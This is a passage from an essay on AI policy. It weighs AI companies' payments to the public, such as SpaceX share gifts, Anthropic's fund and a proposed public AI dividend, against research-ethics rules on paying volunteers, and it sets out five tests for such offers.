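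A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also existed since October. It is meant to carry out an accord between the White House and six developers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has told AI companies to report incidents. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

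Self-regulation can include serious review, since most universities run their own ethics boards. But federal law decides what those boards must check and who may sit on them, and federal officials can step in when they fail. The gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999 had passed ethics review. Both the University of Pennsylvania and James Wilson, who directed the institute that ran the trial, held stock in Genovo, a company that funded the institute's research. Nobody proved that the stock affected anyone's decisions, but the FDA found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules, and in January 2000 it halted the institute's other human trials. An industry body for AI would need someone with similar power above it. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues more mildly in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New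 AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs the government's involvement.

European regulators have broader powers on paper. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, however, so the Commission is closer to an agency that recalls faulty cars than to an ethics committee. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies but cannot block their release.

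### Keeping the money out of the judgment

If a review board finds a study too dangerous for the knowledge it would produce, the researcher cannot win approval by offering each volunteer $50,000, because boards do not count payment as a benefit. This is why Emanuel can argue that money never makes a reasonable study unreasonable.

American regulators have a similar rule. When agencies weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation, the White House budget office tells them to leave out transfers, which are payments that move money from one group to another without creating anything. An AI dividend is a transfer from shareholders to everyone else. By this logic, an official deciding whether to allow a model should ignore the dividend but could count any medicines the model might help discover. But the guidance is for written regulations, and no published rule applies it to the case-by-case decisions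 that the White House now makes about models.

An official might also be the one who demands the money. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to hold up a product can extract concessions from AI companies, because they can't earn revenue from it until the government lets it through. The institute is mainly worried about censorship, but an administration could just as easily ask for shares.

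The events around GPT-5.6 show why the order of decisions matters. OpenAI accepted a limited release on June 26, its talks about a government stake became public on July 2, and a report that the administration had cleared the model followed on July 8. Altman had raised the idea of government stakes long before, and nobody has shown that the talks affected the approval. With a well-run ethics committee, there is no question of whether an offer influenced the approval, because the study's sponsor has nothing to offer the members.

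Altman has proposed a partial remedy. The day before the report on the stake, he called for a US-led international forum to set AI standards. Axios pointed out that this might let the government invest while playing a smaller role in regulation. The forum would help only if it could enforce its standards and the American government did not dominate it.

### Leaving, and what it costs

The Common Rule requires researchers to tell volunteers that they may leave at any time without penalty. That right means little if volunteers who leave lose the whole fee, so the FDA says payment should build up during the study and not depend on finishing it. The FDA allows a small bonus for completion.

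A volunteer in a ten-day study that pays $3,000 might decide on the sixth evening that she has had enough. If she earns $300 a day, she takes home $1,800 and gives up $1,200. If the researchers pay everything at the end, she gives up all $3,000. By the ninth evening, the full $3,000 would depend on her staying one more day, however bad she felt.

Nobody can leave the AI experiment in this way. Cancelling a chatbot subscription does not protect a person from what other people do with chatbots. The nearest counterpart is a collective power to stop, and the export controls in June showed that the government can get a model off the market quickly. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law letting a president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the president discloses the decision and companies can challenge it in court. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act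 and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law.

Even a good law of this kind would not reach every model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has copied them can keep running the model. An approval that nobody can reverse calls for more care beforehand, as does a permanent treatment in research.

None of the current offers makes a recipient pay directly for opposing AI, but recipients could lose money through the share price. Lin reports that two SpaceX shares were worth about $255 at the closing price on November 25. A safety rule that cut the price by a tenth would therefore cost a child about $25. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* that the stock fell about 13 percent between Musk's first and second pledges, amid a sell-off in AI-linked companies.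 That is a drop of about $37 on two shares. Few parents would change their minds about AI for such a sum, but an offer worth thousands of dollars would raise the same problem as a fee that volunteers receive only at the end of a study.

### Checking what people understand

American researchers must begin a consent form with a short summary of the facts most likely to matter to a volunteer. No federal rule requires them to test whether people understood it. Many do anyway, especially in trials that deliberately infect volunteers, where they may give a quiz and turn away people who keep failing it.

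The researcher writes the consent form, so research volunteers also depend on information from the party that wants them to agree. As a safeguard, the board reads the form and can demand changes, but it does not hear everything volunteers are told in the clinic. Fisher and colleagues interviewed a man who had been in about sixty studies. He described a consent form with a long list of possible side effects, and said a staff member had told him that those had happened at higher doses and that his group would not see any. She may have been right, but no committee had reviewed what she told him.

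AI companies are the main source of information about what their models can do, and nobody with the authority of a review board edits what they publish. The government's own benchmark is classified. Trump told agencies to share the results with developers and researchers as appropriate, but did not mention the public. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. After a series of containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". She called for mandatory reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally.

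Families who receive SpaceX shares will get investor disclosures, which other members of the public don't ask for. A listed company must describe the main risks to its business, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads shareholders. But these disclosures cover risks to the investment. A parent could read them all and learn how a ban on an AI model would hurt the stock, but not how likely the model is to harm her.

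It would help if donors at least explained what a payment is for. Al and colleagues want study protocols and consent forms to list reimbursement, compensation and incentives separately, so that volunteers know why they are being paid and why they are paid that amount. An AI company could likewise state whether its payment compensates for a risk, shares a profit or is simply a gift. No current offer specifies an amount as compensation for risk.

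### Five tests for an offer

The research safeguards suggest five questions to ask about any AI benefit:

- Do people receive it whatever they or their government decide about AI? A volunteer who leaves a study keeps what she has earned, and a household that campaigns for a pause should lose nothing by it.
- Is it separate, in time and in authority, from permits and safety rules? The people who approve models should not also negotiate the gift, and nobody should announce it while an approval is pending.
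- Does ownership carry votes? A volunteer can refuse a study for herself. With AI nobody can, so a say in the company's decisions is the nearest substitute.
- Does someone other than the giver control the fund? A review board checks the payment plan partly so that researchers can't change it to hold on to a reluctant volunteer.
- Can recipients sell or decline? Someone who can sell today has less reason to protect the company tomorrow.

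Making an AI dividend unconditional removes the most serious objection. Al and colleagues confine their argument about irresistible incentives to payments that depend on enrolling, and people receive an unconditional dividend without having to agree to anything. Questions about a dividend's design don't cover whether people understand the danger, because even a well-designed dividend can't make up for missing information.

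Here are the answers for three of the offers:

| Test | SpaceX shares | Anthropic's fund | Sanders's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid whatever people or governments decide about AI | Yes for the shares already pledged, but later gifts depend on Musk | Unknown, since Anthropic has not chosen recipients | Yes, though a slowdown in AI would shrink it |
| Separate from permits and safety rules | No known link, but close in time | No known link, but close in time | Partly, through a separate federal commission |
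| Ownership carries votes | Yes, but too few to matter | No | Yes, and the commission casts them |
| Someone other than the giver controls it | Yes, once the shares arrive | No | Yes |
| Recipients can sell or decline | Neither, for up to five years | Nothing to sell | Cash, with nothing to sell |

The SpaceX gift does better on the first test than its critics might expect, because a parent who opposes Musk gets the same two shares as one who admires him. It does worst on the last test because, as Cellini notes, families can't refuse the stock. The White House says that nearly 70 million accounts exist, more than 60 million of them through automatic enrollment. Parents must verify their identity before they can manage an account, and Lin reports that SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts will qualify. A parent who doesn't want the stock therefore doesn't know whether leaving the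 account unclaimed would prevent the gift.

The votes are real but negligible. In October, SpaceX had about 8.25 billion shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion with ten votes each, or about 61.6 billion votes. If the families of 70 million children all voted their two shares per child the same way, they would have about 0.23 percent of the total.

The Treasury could repair the last failure fairly easily. It has allowed gifts of stock to Trump Accounts only since September, under temporary regulations. It could let families swap donated shares for the broad index funds that the accounts normally hold. The child would still have the money as an adult, but the family would no longer have a special interest in one AI developer.

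Anthropic's fund has problems that a regulator could not fix as easily, because Anthropic both gives the money and decides what happens to it. The fund probably won't be able to vote its shares, because Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally bars a company from voting its own stock, including stock it holds through a subsidiary. Anthropic could still choose independent trustees or transfer the shares to a body outside the company.

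Anthropic and Musk look alike on separation in time, since both made their offers as the federal task force was starting work in mid-October. Anthropic announced its fund on the 18th, and Musk made his pledge on the 19th. There is no evidence that either gift was meant to influence the task force, and Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing, which may explain its timing. A payment date fixed years ahead, as Alaska's nearly is, would avoid the suspicion of influence. OpenAI's proposed stake would fail the test of separation more clearly than either gift, because the company raised it with the administration that was deciding on its models.

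Sanders's bill passes the most tests, but two of them conflict. The commission must keep its shares to vote them, but while it holds them, a safety rule that hurts AI companies also cuts the dividend. Alaska solved this dependence by investing its oil money in other things, but a fund that did the same with AI shares would give up its votes as it sold.

But a government can hold voting rights in a company without a share of its profits. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the federal government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions but pays nothing. Congress could give a public commission a similar share in each large AI company and pay the public's dividend out of general taxes. The public would then have a say in how much risk the companies take, and its dividend would not depend much on whether they took more. The commission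 might still use its votes badly, and a president could appoint members who shared his view of the industry.

### Whether companies would still give

One objection is that these safeguards take away the reason to give. Companies may hand out shares partly because they expect something back. If no official could take OpenAI's proposed stake into account, the company might keep the 5 percent. Musk might also lose interest in yearly gifts if families could sell them at once. Families would then be poorer and just as exposed to AI. Critics of payment caps make the same complaint on behalf of research volunteers.

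The objection is strongest against the test of separation from permits, and weaker against the others. Some donors give without seeking an approval. Michael and Susan Dell's $250 gifts, for example, go to children aged ten and under in areas where the median income is below $150,000, and the Dells are not waiting for the government to approve an AI model. Anthropic also keeps work with both commercial and public value, such as discounts for nonprofits, inside the company, and intends the fund for other giving. It may still expect goodwill, which none of the tests forbids.

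Some gifts would probably still disappear. But a benefit that Congress sets by law doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Sanders's bill would collect the stock whether or not the developers wanted to give it, and a tax on AI revenue would be compulsory too, as corporate income tax is. The money would also be less useful as advertising because there would be no donor to thank.

The reply depends on Congress passing the law, and the companies that would lose by it can lobby against it. A tax as heavy as Sanders's might also discourage investment, leaving less wealth to share. People who think AI is moving too fast may not see that as a drawback, but a household that needs the money would.
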